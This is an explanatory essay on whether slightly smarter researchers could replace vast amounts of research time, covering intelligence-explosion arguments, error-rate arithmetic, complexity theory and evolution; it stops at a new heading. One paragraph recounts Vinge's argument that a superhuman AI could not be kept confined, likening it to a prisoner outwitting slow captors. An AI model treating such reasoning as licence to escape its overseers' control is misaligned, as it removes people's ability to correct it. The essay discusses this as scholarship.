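# Smarter Researchers or More Time: When a Small Gain in Intelligence Could Replace a Million Years of Work

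## The claim, where it comes from, and the arithmetic behind it

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which machines design better machines, which then design even better ones, until machine intelligence far exceeds human intelligence. Mathematicians, philosophers and AI researchers have argued since the 1960s about whether this could happen and how fast. One recurring claim, often made only in passing, is that researchers who were only slightly more intelligent might quickly solve a problem that would hold up ordinary scientists for an enormous time, such as a million years.

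If the claim holds for the problems that matter, a forecast that adds up the human effort still needed will be badly wrong once better minds start work, and hiring more people or waiting longer will be a poor substitute for better thinking. If it fails, even a very capable machine will have to do most of the same work, and the human effort still needed will remain a fair measure of the work left.

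The claim concerns a bottleneck, meaning a single obstacle that holds up a whole line of research until somebody overcomes it. The hot-air balloon may be an example. Ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had the cloth, the rope and the fire, yet historians know of no balloon that carried a person before the Montgolfier brothers' flights of 1783. What was missing for all that time was apparently an idea. (Perhaps hardly anyone was trying, of course, and good cloth was expensive, so the example is suggestive at best.)

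### Speed, quantity and quality

Whether the claim is plausible depends on what "more intelligence" means. It can mean speed, which is doing the same thinking in less time. It can mean quantity, which is having more researchers, or more copies of a program, working at once. Or it can mean quality, which is thinking better at each step by choosing better directions or grasping ideas that others cannot.

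Speed and quantity can both be measured in researcher-years, where one researcher-year is the work one researcher does in a year. A mind that runs a thousand times faster than a person produces a thousand researcher-years every calendar year. A thousand ordinary researchers produce the same amount minus a parallel penalty, the loss from duplicating one another's work or waiting for one another. Either can therefore roughly substitute for more time. Quality is harder to convert because it changes how much a researcher-year accomplishes. The exchange rate is the amount of extra time or computation that gives the same result as a given gain in quality. The claim is that this rate is extremely high for some problems.

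In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) made much the same distinction. He used "weak superhumanity" for a humanlike mind that only runs faster and "strong superhumanity" for one that is more than that. He doubted that a dog's mind would reach any human insight, however fast it ran, and he thought too much speculation about superintelligence was based on the weak kind.

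Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a related point in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002). He observed that six people have a fair advantage over one person, but one person has an enormous advantage over six chimpanzees. In his view, people put teams on hard problems because they can't put one bigger human on them. The comparison shows that quality can beat quantity. But the gap between a chimpanzee and a person is large, so the comparison leaves open whether a *small* gain in quality could do the same.

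### From Good's machine to Yudkowsky's bottleneck

The British statistician I. J. Good started the discussion in 1965. In a passage that Vinge quotes, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century, but nobody did. His argument is about quality, and in the passage he doesn't estimate how long people would have needed to make the same progress unaided.

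Vinge wrote that developments people had expected only in "a million years", if ever, would likely arrive within the next century. He argued by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection works, because each trial has to happen in the world. People can run trials in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Machines that ran such simulations even faster would create a gap as wide as the one between people and the lower animals.

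Vinge puts the million years in quotation marks and gives no calculation for it, so it is best read as an idiom for "longer than anyone could wait". His reasoning is also more about speed than quality, at least at that point in the essay. He goes on to recommend strong superhumanity as the better guide to what might happen, but he describes little of it, conceding that it is hard to say what it would be like.

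Yudkowsky's early writing also slides between speed and quality. In November 1996, Yudkowsky (1996) announced an essay, *Staring into the Singularity*. *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (Papworth, 2005) reproduces its opening argument, which is purely about speed. If computing speed doubles every two years of work, and AIs running on those computers take over the work, then speed doubles every two years as the AIs experience them. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and the total never exceeds four years.

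Two weeks later, in the mailing-list post *Re: Singularity-worship*, Yudkowsky (1996) made a different kind of claim. He described future minds whose basic concepts human brains are inadequate to comprehend and "could only simulate through billions of years of labor". This claim is about the quality of thought, but it also expresses the gap in years of work, and it closely resembles the modern form of the claim. He also tried to define smartness as the measure of what a mind finds obvious, what it finds obvious in retrospect, what it can invent and what it can comprehend. He suggested that the difference between inventing something and comprehending it once someone else has invented it is somewhat like the difference between P and NP in complexity theory, roughly the difference between problems a computer can solve quickly and problems whose solutions it can check quickly. He supported the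 figure of billions of years with an outline of a cognitive model but no calculation.

Yudkowsky's fullest early discussion of bottlenecks came two years later, in *Singularity Analysis* (1998). There he replied to the philosopher Max More, who accepted that human-level AI would come but doubted that drastically superhuman thinkers would follow at once. Yudkowsky considered a seed AI, a program that starts out duller than a person and improves by redesigning itself. He tracked its power (the raw computing available to it), efficiency (how much intelligence it gets out of a given amount of power) and intelligence. Greater intelligence lets the program optimize its own code, which raises efficiency, which raises intelligence again. The AI has bottlenecked when the gains in efficiency become too small to keep this cycle going.

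Yudkowsky wrote that a program stuck at a bottleneck may get through by "brute time". It widens and deepens its searches, in effect running ten times slower to gain ten times the power, until it is past the bottleneck. He added that this may not be enough if the bottleneck has deep architectural causes.

He guessed that a seed AI would get stuck on architecture, because a program that does not understand its own design can tune its parts but cannot invent new ones. His precedent was EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that devised its own rules of thumb. Its acknowledged limitation was that it could not program new domains for itself. He expected progress to hit a bottleneck and then rise sharply, though he granted that More could be right.

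The 1998 passage is narrower than the general claim, because the bottleneck it describes is the AI's own improvement. It does suggest that some obstacles can be overcome with enough time and that others may not be. One example from a single program is weak support for either point, and Yudkowsky labelled the page a series of educated guesses. He has since declared on his website that everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier is completely obsolete. These texts show where the idea came from, but they are poor evidence that it is true.

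The 2002 paper treats the mechanism more carefully. For an AI whose self-improvement works like a classical search through possibilities, Yudkowsky expected "an exponential investment for a linear improvement", meaning that each further gain of the same size takes several times as much computing as the last. He also noted that the evolutionary line from *Australopithecus* to modern humans took about five million years to multiply prefrontal brain capacity by six, relative to other primates, while computing power that doubles every eighteen months grows sixfold in 3.9 years. But this compares hardware, and he concedes that intelligence is more a matter of software.

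Other writers have repeated the claim in stronger and weaker forms. An essay on the website Intelligence Explosion argues that a human programmer can make innovations in a day that evolution could not have found in billions of years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosopher Will MacAskill and a co-author, makes the much milder claim that AI could accelerate research enough to bring about a century of technological progress in a few years. That would be a speed-up of perhaps twenty or thirty times, which a large workforce of fast machines might achieve without being any smarter than the people they replaced.

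The economist Robin Hanson raised the main objection early, in an exchange quoted in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* (Yudkowsky, 1998). He argued that if progress in AI came from half a dozen big insights, someone could write them on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. Because this is not the case, Hanson concluded that what matters is a mass of little insights, which take years of reading and experience to accumulate. Yudkowsky answered with a newly reported finding from evolutionary biology that counted against the view that adaptation consists only of many tiny mutations.

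Hanson's objection has force, but counting insights doesn't settle how much better thinking would help. When a problem is made of many small steps, better thinking can hardly help at all or help disproportionately. Arithmetic shows what makes the difference.

### A problem of 145 steps

Suppose solving a problem takes 145 steps, all of which must be right. Let *p*, the step success rate, be the probability that a researcher gets a given step right. For simplicity, assume that *p* is the same for every step and that steps succeed or fail independently. Suppose also that the researcher can't tell whether any step was right until they have finished all 145 and tested the result.

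The probability that a full attempt succeeds is *p* multiplied by itself 145 times, or *p*^145. The expected number of full attempts is one divided by that:

expected attempts = 1/*p*^145

For a researcher with *p* = 0.909, who goes wrong about once in eleven steps, the answer is about a million. For a researcher with *p* = 0.98 it is about 19. If a full attempt takes a year, the first can expect to work for a million years and the second for 19. (The numbers describe no real problem; 145 and 0.909 simply happen to give something close to a million.)

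In this case the claim is true. Raising the step success rate *p* from 0.909 to 0.98 is worth about as much as having 54,000 times as much time. Adding researchers would also work, but it would take a great many of them. If a million researchers with *p* = 0.909 worked independently for one year, the chance that at least one would succeed is slightly over 60 per cent.

The second researcher is only about 8 per cent more likely to get a given step right, but makes about three mistakes in a typical attempt, compared with the first researcher's thirteen or so. Anyone who says "slightly more intelligent" needs to specify the scale, because a slight gain in success rate can be a large fall in the error rate, and the error rate is what matters over a long chain of steps.

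Yudkowsky used the same multiplication in 2002 to explain why complex organs need genes that a whole species shares. If five independent genes each contributed one part of an eye, and each occurred in 20 per cent of a population, only one individual in 3,125 (0.2 to the fifth power) would be born with a complete eye.

If the researcher can check each step before starting the next, and retry it when it is wrong, the whole chain no longer has to be right in one go. Each step takes 1/*p* tries on average, so the whole problem takes 145/*p* single-step tries. The first researcher needs about 160 and the second about 148, a difference of 8 per cent instead of 54,000 times.

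Most real work presumably falls somewhere between these two extremes. The table below adds two intermediate cases, in which the researcher can check the work only after every five steps or every 29 and must redo the whole block if the check fails. The figures count attempts at single steps.

| When a check is possible | *p* = 0.909 | *p* = 0.98 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every step | 160 | 148 | 1.08 |
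| After every 5 steps | 234 | 160 | 1.5 |
| After every 29 steps | about 2,300 | about 260 | 9 |
| Only at the end | about 148 million | about 2,700 | about 54,000 |

Every row has the same problem and the same two researchers, and only the frequency of checking changes. The better researcher's advantage is almost nothing at the top of the table and enormous at the bottom. Hanson's mass of little insights belongs near the top if each insight can be checked as it arrives, and near the bottom if nobody can tell the good ones from the bad until they are all in place.

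The formula also shows how much extra time helps. With no checks and *p* = 0.909, each tenfold increase in attempts lets a researcher take on a problem only about 24 steps longer with the same chance of success. This is Yudkowsky's exponential investment for a linear improvement. At *p* = 0.98, each tenfold increase adds about 114 steps. That is much better, but the improvement is still linear, and the second researcher also needs a million attempts once the problem reaches about 685 steps.

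Some critics expect little from AI because difficulty can grow this steeply. Gwern, a writer on AI and statistics, sets out their argument: for many algorithms, a problem only a few times larger becomes hopeless, so a superior intelligence soon reaches the same limit as everyone else. He rejects it because it neglects the many conditions under which the theorems about computational complexity are valid. The example supports him in at least one respect, since a researcher facing 145 steps can look for a shorter route. Someone with the first researcher's *p* = 0.909 who found a route of 31 steps would also need only about 19 attempts. Choosing a better direction is part of the quality of thinking, and it can help as much as making fewer mistakes.

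Two assumptions behind the numbers are questionable. The first is that repeated attempts are independent. A researcher who gets a step wrong will often get it wrong in the same way next time, so a million attempts are worth less than the formula suggests, and quality matters more. The second is that all the steps are equally hard. Suppose 144 steps are routine while one succeeds only once in a million tries. Checking after every step doesn't help with the hard one, since the researcher still needs about a million tries to get through it. Someone who could manage that step once in twenty tries would finish the whole problem in under 200. The claim then holds again, provided that a slight gain in general intelligence could raise the odds on one hard step from one in a million to one in twenty, which no formula can show.

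### Zero chances and unavoidable waiting

If the success rate is zero for even one step, the expected number of attempts is infinite, and neither more time nor more colleagues with the same gap would help. This is the extreme case of Yudkowsky's architectural bottleneck, in which a step needs an idea that this kind of mind cannot form. A gain in quality that raised the chance from zero to one in a thousand would then have no equivalent in extra time. People disagree about whether human researchers face any such steps, and a chance that looks like zero may only be very small.

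The other limit works against the claim. Suppose that a share *w* of the total time goes on waiting for the outside world, for cells to grow or a telescope to gather light, and that the rest is thinking. If thinking becomes *s* times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1/(*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*)

However large *s* becomes, the overall speedup never exceeds 1/*w*. Computer engineers call the formula Amdahl's law. If a tenth of the time is spent waiting (*w* = 0.1), thinking a thousand times faster makes the work as a whole about 9.9 times faster. Even instantaneous thinking makes it only ten times faster, so a problem that would have taken a million years still takes a hundred thousand.

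The technology writer Kevin Kelly uses this kind of limit to argue against the idea of a sudden intelligence explosion. On his site The Technium, he calls the mistaken belief that thinking alone is enough "thinkism". He argues that without experiments, prototypes and failures, an intelligence can have thoughts but no results, and that a goal such as human immortality would take many generations of experiments on living organisms.

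Kelly is right about speed, but his argument is weaker against quality, because how much waiting a problem involves depends partly on how well the researchers think. If thinking took no time in the example of 145 steps with no intermediate checks, but each attempt ended in a year-long experiment, all the time would be spent waiting and faster thinking would gain nothing. The researcher with *p* = 0.909 would still have to run about a million experiments, while the one with *p* = 0.98 would have to run about 19. The limit of 1/*w* applies only to the waiting that no researcher, however good, could avoid. Kelly partly concedes this when he grants that a super AI would ask questions no human would ask.

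The arithmetic cannot establish how much of the waiting in a given science is avoidable, how often its researchers can check a step, or whether any step is beyond them. These are questions of fact, and natural selection, board games, language models, protein structures, gifted scientists, automated AI research and AI safety each provide some evidence on how they apply to real research.

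## Whether a slow mind with unlimited time could match a smarter one

Vinge doubted that a dog's mind running at high speed would reach a human insight, even after a thousand years of experience as a dog. At a million times normal speed, those thousand years would take less than nine hours.

Vinge's dog example is part of his argument that nobody could keep a superhuman AI locked up. He began with an easier case, a person shut in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would almost certainly find a way out within several years of their own time. Vinge called a mind that is only faster than ours weakly superhuman, and guessed that it would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, which at a million to one is tens of thousands of years of thought. He used the dog to show that strong superhumanity would require more than speed. Five years later, in a mailing-list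 debate of September 1998, he wrote that uploads (human minds copied onto computers) would also be only weakly superhuman if all they gained was speed. Even if they were immortal, they would remain within "the compass of the original blueprint".

The example is convincing for dogs, but several of Vinge's critics thought it did not apply to people, because human minds have passed a threshold that dogs' minds have not.

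### The argument that people can already think anything

The critics' argument comes from the theory of computation. A Turing machine is an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following a fixed table of rules. The mathematician Alan Turing described it in 1936 and showed that one such machine, now called universal, can do whatever any other does if it is given the other machine's table. A person with a pencil and enough paper can also follow a table of rules, so a person is universal too. If a superhuman mind is a program running on a computer, a person could in principle carry out the same program by hand, and the superhuman mind's only advantages would be speed and memory.

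Damien Sullivan, a contributor to the same mailing list, summarized this view in the post *Re: The Singularity* (Sullivan, 1998): "If the computer can emulate me, I can emulate the computer." He thought that believers in incomprehensible AI were inconsistent because they relied on Turing's results to argue that a machine could match a human mind, then assumed that the machine would go on to do something beyond what Turing's machines can do. He conceded that a person might run out of memory, and that understanding might come too late to be useful. He compared this to an old processor trying to break codes that a much newer one generates and changes every day. Hanson (1998) agreed with Sullivan in *Incomprehensible Minds*, writing that if a superintelligence were as far beyond people as people are beyond ants, that would suggest a terrible failing in the sciences of mind.

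The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave a clearer version in *The Singularity Is Far* (2008). The notion that gave him real trouble was that future AIs would be no more comprehensible to people than people are to dogs. One might similarly expect some kind of computer to surpass Turing machines as far as they surpass finite automata, which are machines with a fixed amount of memory. A finite automaton can't check whether the brackets match in formulas of any length, however long it runs, because with deep enough nesting it loses count. That is a real difference in kind. But Aaronson pointed out that there is a ceiling. Above a certain threshold every machine can simulate every other, and they differ only in how fast they do it. He granted that someone who thought ten thousand times faster than an ordinary person would be impressive, but people could still follow that mind's history "in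 extreme slow motion". (One day of it would take about 27 years.)

The physicist David Deutsch makes the strongest claim, that people are universal explainers, able to explain anything that can be explained. The forum discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* includes a passage from his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) answering the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had speculated that parts of reality might be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch replied that if the missing capacity is speed and memory, computers can supply it, just as pencil and paper have for centuries. If it is anything else, he thinks the claim amounts to saying that part of the world has no explanation. In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker*, a public dialogue with the psychologist, he said his own computer was very close to a universal machine, differing only in that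 its memory is finite and it will eventually break down.

Deutsch claims more than Turing proved. Universality means that a person can carry out any program they're given, but it doesn't follow that they will come up with the right explanation on their own.

### Carrying out the steps without understanding them

Answering Sullivan in *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky accepted that a person with endless time and paper could simulate any program, but denied that simulating a program amounts to understanding it. His example was a process whose output a Turing machine needs at least a quintillion (10^18) states to produce. He argued that a person could work through this process by hand but never understand its behaviour as a whole, because a human brain has only about 10^14 synapses (connections between nerve cells) to represent it.

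Comparing states with synapses is rather loose, but comparing bits with bits makes the gap wider. A table of 10^18 states takes roughly 10^20 bits. A brain that stored ten bits at every synapse would hold 10^15 bits, about a hundred thousand times too few.

Yudkowsky doubted that anything so large would come up. His more serious point was that a sufficiently smart mind could write a short program that a person can read in full without grasping the important facts about it, because too many properties interact on too many levels. A few dozen components could be enough. A dog might learn to push a Turing machine's symbols around without understanding them. Likewise, Yudkowsky wrote, he could simulate all of someone's neurons by hand and probably never glimpse their thoughts.

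In the September debate, Sullivan made a good case that external memory such as paper does more than keep records, because it also frees part of the brain for creativity and criticism. He accepted that even with plenty of paper, a person might not be able to keep track of a 1990s processor's design, and that engineers might need earlier computers to help. Companies do build the Boeing 747, even though Sullivan said he had heard that no one person can fully understand it.

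External memory works well when a problem divides into parts that one person can understand, as an aircraft divides into engines, wings and wiring. Yudkowsky was worried about problems that do not divide. Thirty components can form 435 pairs, 4,060 groups of three and over a billion groups of all sizes. If the behaviour of the whole depended on every group separately, a complete list would fit easily on a modern hard drive, but somebody reading one entry a second would need 34 years to finish and would have forgotten most of it by then. Writing more down would not help them see a pattern in it. Whether any important scientific problem is like this is unclear. Scientists have mostly succeeded with problems that do divide, but these are also the problems they would probably solve first.

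Suppose someone simulates a smarter mind by hand, and the simulated mind designs a drug that works. A contributor to the discussion of Deutsch would say that the person running the simulation has computed the design without understanding it. The contributor's own example was the Ackermann function, whose values become enormous almost immediately. They wrote that they could probably compute one of the larger values with an infinite notebook and infinite time, but that this would have little to do with being able to tell themselves a story about the result.

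That seems right, but it matters little to the million-year claim. Once the design is on paper, chemists can make and test the drug, which removes the bottleneck. The time needed to work through the computation by hand is a more serious difficulty. Estimates of the brain's computing power vary enormously, but 10^15 operations a second is a rough guess. If the smarter mind uses no more than that and the person with the pencil manages one operation a second, one second of the smarter mind's thought would take 32 million years to work through, and a million years of labour would cover about a thirtieth of a second.

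The person also needs to have the program before starting. Sullivan's line assumes that the computer's rules are already available to copy. Researchers stuck on a problem don't have such rules, or they would run them on a computer. They have to find a program that solves the problem, and being universal doesn't give them a way to find it or an estimate of how long that will take.

### A better method against a faster machine

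Sullivan's argument relied on the fact that all universal machines can compute the same functions. The physicist Michael Nielsen (1998) objected in July of that year, in another post headed *Re: The Singularity*, that different machines may need very different physical resources to do so. He thought it plausible, though not certain, that an ordinary computer would need more resources than the observed universe contains to simulate some processes involving a few hundred qubits, the units of information in a quantum computer. (Listing the full state of 300 qubits takes 2^300 numbers, or about 10^90, while the observed universe contains an estimated 10^80 atoms.) No one could simulate a process that demanding with any realistic supply of paper.

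Hanson asked whether this was the kind of incomprehensibility that mattered, and Nielsen replied that he didn't think it was. His example was Shor's algorithm, a method for factoring large numbers on a quantum computer. Experts believe no brain or ordinary computer can efficiently follow its operations in detail, yet the mathematician Peter Shor invented it and proved that it works. Nielsen compared this with thermodynamics, which gives general laws for a gas without tracking the molecules. Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, thought even insects can have a rough but useful understanding of things too complex for them to follow. A butterfly knows nothing of human society, but it treats a person as a large animal to avoid, and Finney counted that as a success for the butterfly's model of the world.

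Understanding a process and being able to carry it out are different abilities, and a person can have either one without the other. Understanding is usually more useful for research because it is how people find better methods, and a better method can help more than any realistic amount of speed.

Suppose one method solves a problem of size *n* in 2^*n* steps and another solves it in *n*^2. The steps in the first method double each time *n* goes up by one, which is called exponential growth. The second method is polynomial, meaning that its steps grow as a fixed power of *n*. On a machine that does a billion steps a second, the two methods take the following times.

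| *n* | 2^*n* steps | *n*^2 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.001 seconds | 0.4 microseconds |
| 40 | 18 minutes | 1.6 microseconds |
| 60 | 36.5 years | 3.6 microseconds |
| 80 | 38 million years | 6.4 microseconds |
| 100 | 40 trillion years | 10 microseconds |

At *n* = 60, switching from the 2^*n* method to the *n*^2 method saves as much time as making the machine about 320 trillion times faster, and this factor keeps rising with *n*. Someone using the *n*^2 method with a pencil, at one step a second, would finish the 3,600 steps in an hour, while the machine using the 2^*n* method would take 36.5 years. Making that machine a thousand times faster would let it handle a problem of size 70 instead of 60 in the same 36.5 years, and making it a million times faster would get it to 80. A thousandfold gain in speed would take the person using the *n*^2 method from 60 to about 1,900 in the same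 hour.

Strictly speaking, this is a difference in speed, but in practice it is a difference in kind. Aaronson argued along these lines in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), using the example of a machine that passes for a person by looking up every reply in a giant table. The table is possible in principle, because there are finitely many conversations of limited length. But an alphabet of thirty symbols allows about 10^148 messages of a hundred characters, so nobody could ever build the table. Since such a machine is trivially possible in principle, Aaronson thought that people who deny that machines can think should argue about efficiency. It seems that people who maintain that humans can already think anything should also argue about efficiency.

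His later argument limits his 2008 slow-motion remark but doesn't contradict it. Simulating another machine step by step usually takes only a modest multiple of that machine's running time, so a slower mind that has the smarter mind's program falls behind at a fairly steady rate. If the slower mind has to solve the same problem by a worse method, it may fall behind by a factor that nearly doubles each time *n* increases by one.

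The AI researcher Marcus Hutter also separated speed from intelligence in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). He argued that if a simulated society and its surroundings speed up together, the inhabitants notice no difference and make no more progress in each of their own years than before. He then asked whether intelligence has an upper limit. His candidate for the most intelligent possible agent is AIXI, a mathematical ideal that considers every program that might explain its observations. No computer can run AIXI, but in earlier work Hutter had described a reduced version that considers only programs up to a chosen length of *l* bits. The time it needs grows as 2^*l*.

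A researcher with unlimited time and no good ideas is roughly in the position of someone searching for a program by trying every possible one. At a billion programs a second, trying every program 60 bits long takes 36.5 years, and 60 bits is less than eight characters of ordinary text.

For some problems, there may be no better method to find. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Deutsch conceded that nobody could solve many cases of the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities, within the age of the universe. Comparing every possible trip through 20 cities would take nearly two years at a billion trips a second. A method from 1962 needs about *n*^2 × 2^*n* steps, which at the same rate would take under half a second for 20 cities but over 130,000 years for 60. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method that works on every list, and most computer scientists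 believe that none exists. If they are right, the worst cases would defeat a superhuman mind at only slightly larger sizes than they defeat everyone else. But the cases people care about can be easier than the worst ones. In 2006 the mathematician William Cook and colleagues proved that they had found the shortest route through 85,900 points.

Hanson had argued against Vinge that a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels at least in a general way, though perhaps slowly. In his 1998 reply, Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this, only an intuition. He had also come to find it plausible that the conscious part of a superhuman mind would be no deeper than a person's mind, but would draw on extraordinarily good intuition. Such a mind's advantage would be in knowing where to look, and people could presumably follow much of what it did once it had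 shown them.

The universality argument gives good reason to think that no answer is strictly out of human reach, as long as somebody could write it down and recognise it as correct. A person who tried every string of symbols would reach it eventually, so a chance of success that looks like zero is probably just very small. But the argument applies equally to a problem that would take a patient researcher a weekend and to one that would take 40 trillion years. The time needed depends on whether a short method exists and how hard it is to discover. Complexity theory measures how many steps a method takes, not how long people need to think of it, so it can't show whether a slightly better mind would think of it much sooner.

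## Natural selection and human designers

Natural selection took millions of years to solve some design problems, such as flight, that people have since solved in decades. Organisms vary, the variants that leave more offspring become more common, and their descendants vary again. This process has no foresight. A mutation spreads if it helps its carriers now, so one that would help only after three further changes has no advantage until those changes occur.

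Natural selection is slow, but it is far better than trying every possibility. A human genome has about three billion letters, and in four billion years life can have tried only a vanishingly small fraction of the sequences of that length. Selection does better because it keeps what works and builds on it. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin devised a model for calculating how much this helps.

### Programs that name large numbers

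Chaitin (2010) gave the proofs in *To a Mathematical Theory of Evolution and Biological Creativity*. In 2012 he presented the model again in a chapter, *Life as Evolving Software*, and a book, *Proving Darwin*. An organism in the model is a computer program that outputs a whole number, and the larger the number, the fitter the organism. A mutation is also a program, which takes the organism as input and outputs a changed one. If the new organism outputs a larger number, it replaces the old one. A mutation *n* bits long has probability 1/2^*n*, so short mutations are more likely than long ones.

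The target is the largest number that any program of up to *N* bits can name. One way to reach it, which Chaitin calls exhaustive search, is to wait for a single mutation that writes out the best program from scratch, without using the existing organism. That mutation is about *N* bits long, so finding it takes about 2^*N* tries, and each further bit doubles the wait.

The other two ways depend on Ω, the probability that a program written by tossing a coin for each bit will eventually halt. Anyone who knows the first *N* binary digits of Ω can calculate a number about as large as the target, so an organism can improve by carrying a more accurate estimate of Ω. Chaitin uses a series of mutations that raise the estimate by 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8 and so on. If a mutation raises the estimate above Ω, the new program never halts, and the old one stays. This is like weighing a parcel by adding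 smaller and smaller weights and removing any that tip the scale.

A designer who knows this method applies the mutations in order and needs about *N* tries. Under random mutation, each has to turn up by chance, but the wait is short because the program for the *k*th mutation only has to specify *k*. It appears about once in every *k* tries, or somewhat less often, and mutations that arrive in the wrong order do no harm. Adding up the waits gives about *N*^2 tries multiplied by a logarithmic factor, which is between *N*^2 and *N*^3.

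For *N* = 45, ignoring constant factors and allowing one try a second, the figures are as follows.

| Method | Tries | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search, 2^*N* | 35 trillion | 1.1 million years |
| Cumulative random mutation, *N*^2 to *N*^3 | 2,025 to 91,125 | 34 minutes to 25 hours |
| Deliberate design, *N* | 45 | 45 seconds |

Nearly all of the reduction from a million years occurs between the first and second rows, before intelligence plays any part. Keeping partial successes eliminates the exponential search time, and foresight then reduces the time by a further factor of between 45 and about 2,000. That is a large reduction, but a random process could make up the difference in a day. Chaitin proved that random mutation is at least this fast, but not that it must be slower than design.

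However, the model unrealistically assumes an oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program will halt. Turing proved that no program can do this for every program. Chaitin uses the oracle to reject both organisms and mutations that would run for ever, which provides a perfect intermediate check at every step without any computation. He thought it legitimate to use the oracle on organisms but questionable to use it on mutations. According to *Emergence and algorithmic information dynamics of systems and observers* (2021), the mathematician Felipe Abrahão later obtained the same rate for programs with limited running time, so the result may depend less on the oracle than it first appears.

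A further difficulty is that the mutations can rewrite a whole organism at once. In *An Algorithmic God*, Chaitin (2015) admitted that they are "a far cry" from the small changes that molecular biologists observe in DNA. With ordinary changes of a few bits, he had been unable to show that progress would accumulate at all. *Algorithmically probable mutations reproduce aspects of evolution* (2017) also gives an exponential time if all mutations are equally likely. Some of the speed in the middle row therefore comes from a large supply of useful mutations, as well as from keeping the good ones.

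For a television programme in 2013, Aaronson coloured a chessboard in two colours so that no two neighbouring squares matched. There are 2^64 ways to colour the board and only two are right, so trying them all at one a second could take hundreds of billions of years. Someone who sees the pattern needs 64 moves. A third method, which needs neither an oracle nor clever mutations, is to pick two neighbouring squares at random, change one of them if they match, and repeat. In *The SuperScott and Morgan Freeman FAQ*, Aaronson reported that this takes about 5,000 steps, or less than an hour and a half at one a second.

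Aaronson acknowledged that the chessboard is an easy case. If P and NP are different, as most computer scientists believe, there must be problems on which every method of this kind fails. He added that no theory explains from first principles why four billion years was a reasonable time for natural selection to produce complex life and 40 million was not. On the other hand, people who look for an elegant solution can do worse than a random search. He gave the example of arranging 64 bits in a circle so that every run of six is different, which he remembered as tricky to solve from principles but quick to solve by trial and adjustment.

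### What one improvement costs in a real population

In Chaitin's model a successful mutation takes over immediately. In nature it has to spread through a population, and biologists have formulas for how long that takes. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, gives two of them. If a mutation raises its carrier's expected number of offspring by a fraction *s*, then

chance of spreading to everyone = 2*s*

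generations needed = 2 ln(population size)/*s*

Take a mutation that gives a 1 per cent advantage in a population of 10,000. It has a 2 per cent chance of spreading, so it must arise about fifty times before it catches on, and it then needs about 1,840 generations. At 25 years a generation that is 46,000 years for one improvement. Many improvements can spread at the same time if they are independent, but a mutation that is useful only in the presence of another has to wait until the other is common. A hundred such improvements, each dependent on the one before, would take about 4.6 million years even if no time went on waiting for the right mutation to arise. (They could overlap a little, so this is a rough figure.)

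The main reason people can design so much faster than natural selection is probably that an engineer who knew which hundred changes to make could put them all in one drawing. People can also run trials in their heads, as Vinge noted, and keep a part that is useless on its own because they know what it is for. In the essay *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, Yudkowsky dates the real accumulation of human knowledge to roughly the last four hundred years and lists transistors, rockets and nuclear power plants among the results. But he concedes that nobody can build a self-replicating system the size of a butterfly.

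This comparison is easy to overstate. Natural selection was not directed at making transistors, and engineers did not have to make their own brains first. The comparison is also between a process with no intelligence and one with a good deal of it. The step from apes to humans is closer to the small gain in intelligence that the paper considers, because apes and humans have similar brains.

### What the hominid record implies

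Yudkowsky puts the human brain at around four times the size of a chimpanzee's. *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, had a brain close to an ape's in size. Common estimates of brain volume are about 450 cubic centimetres for *Australopithecus* and 1,350 for modern humans, which makes the human brain nearer three times as large. Yudkowsky divides the five million years from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* into 3.2 million years before *Homo erectus* and 1.8 million after.

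If better brains had become steadily harder to produce, the second stage should have been much longer than the first, perhaps ten times as long, but it was shorter. He acknowledges that nobody knows whether the two stages involved equal improvements, but replies that brain size, tools and signs of language all seem to advance at a steady or slightly rising pace. Rough figures for brain volume agree. If early *Homo erectus* had a brain of about 800 cubic centimetres, brains grew by around 110 cubic centimetres per million years in the first stage and around 300 in the second.

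He also argues from the brain's energy use, which is about a fifth of the body's total. Suppose a mutation lets a brain do the same work with less tissue. If extra thinking were worth little, selection would favour a smaller brain, leaving more energy for something else, such as the immune system. Hominid brains grew instead, so extra thinking must have remained worth the energy it used. Economists see the same effect in lighting, where cheaper light can lead people to spend more on it in total.

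Yudkowsky concludes that evolution did not run into sharply diminishing returns on intelligence, and that progress did not require exponentially more hardware. Five million years of improvement required only a fourfold increase in brain size. He cautions that this tells us little quantitatively, because most of the difference between people and chimpanzees is probably in how the brain works rather than its size, and fossils provide little evidence of how brains worked.

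The argument's obvious weakness is that selection on brains may have become stronger. Once hominids were competing mainly through intelligence, each million years may have contained far more selection for it than the one before, so progress could have stayed steady even as returns fell. Yudkowsky grants that the pressure probably rose, but answers that each mutation still had to give enough advantage to spread, so the benefit of a single improvement can't have fallen to almost nothing.

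That answer is about offspring, but the million-year claim is about solving problems. Someone who is slightly better than a rival at winning allies or mates may get most of the reward. Yudkowsky notes that work on protein folding offers no such disproportionate reward for a slight advantage. The hominid record is therefore decent evidence that natural selection could keep improving brains at a steady rate, but much weaker evidence about how many years of thought each improvement saved.

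### Cleverness or accumulated culture

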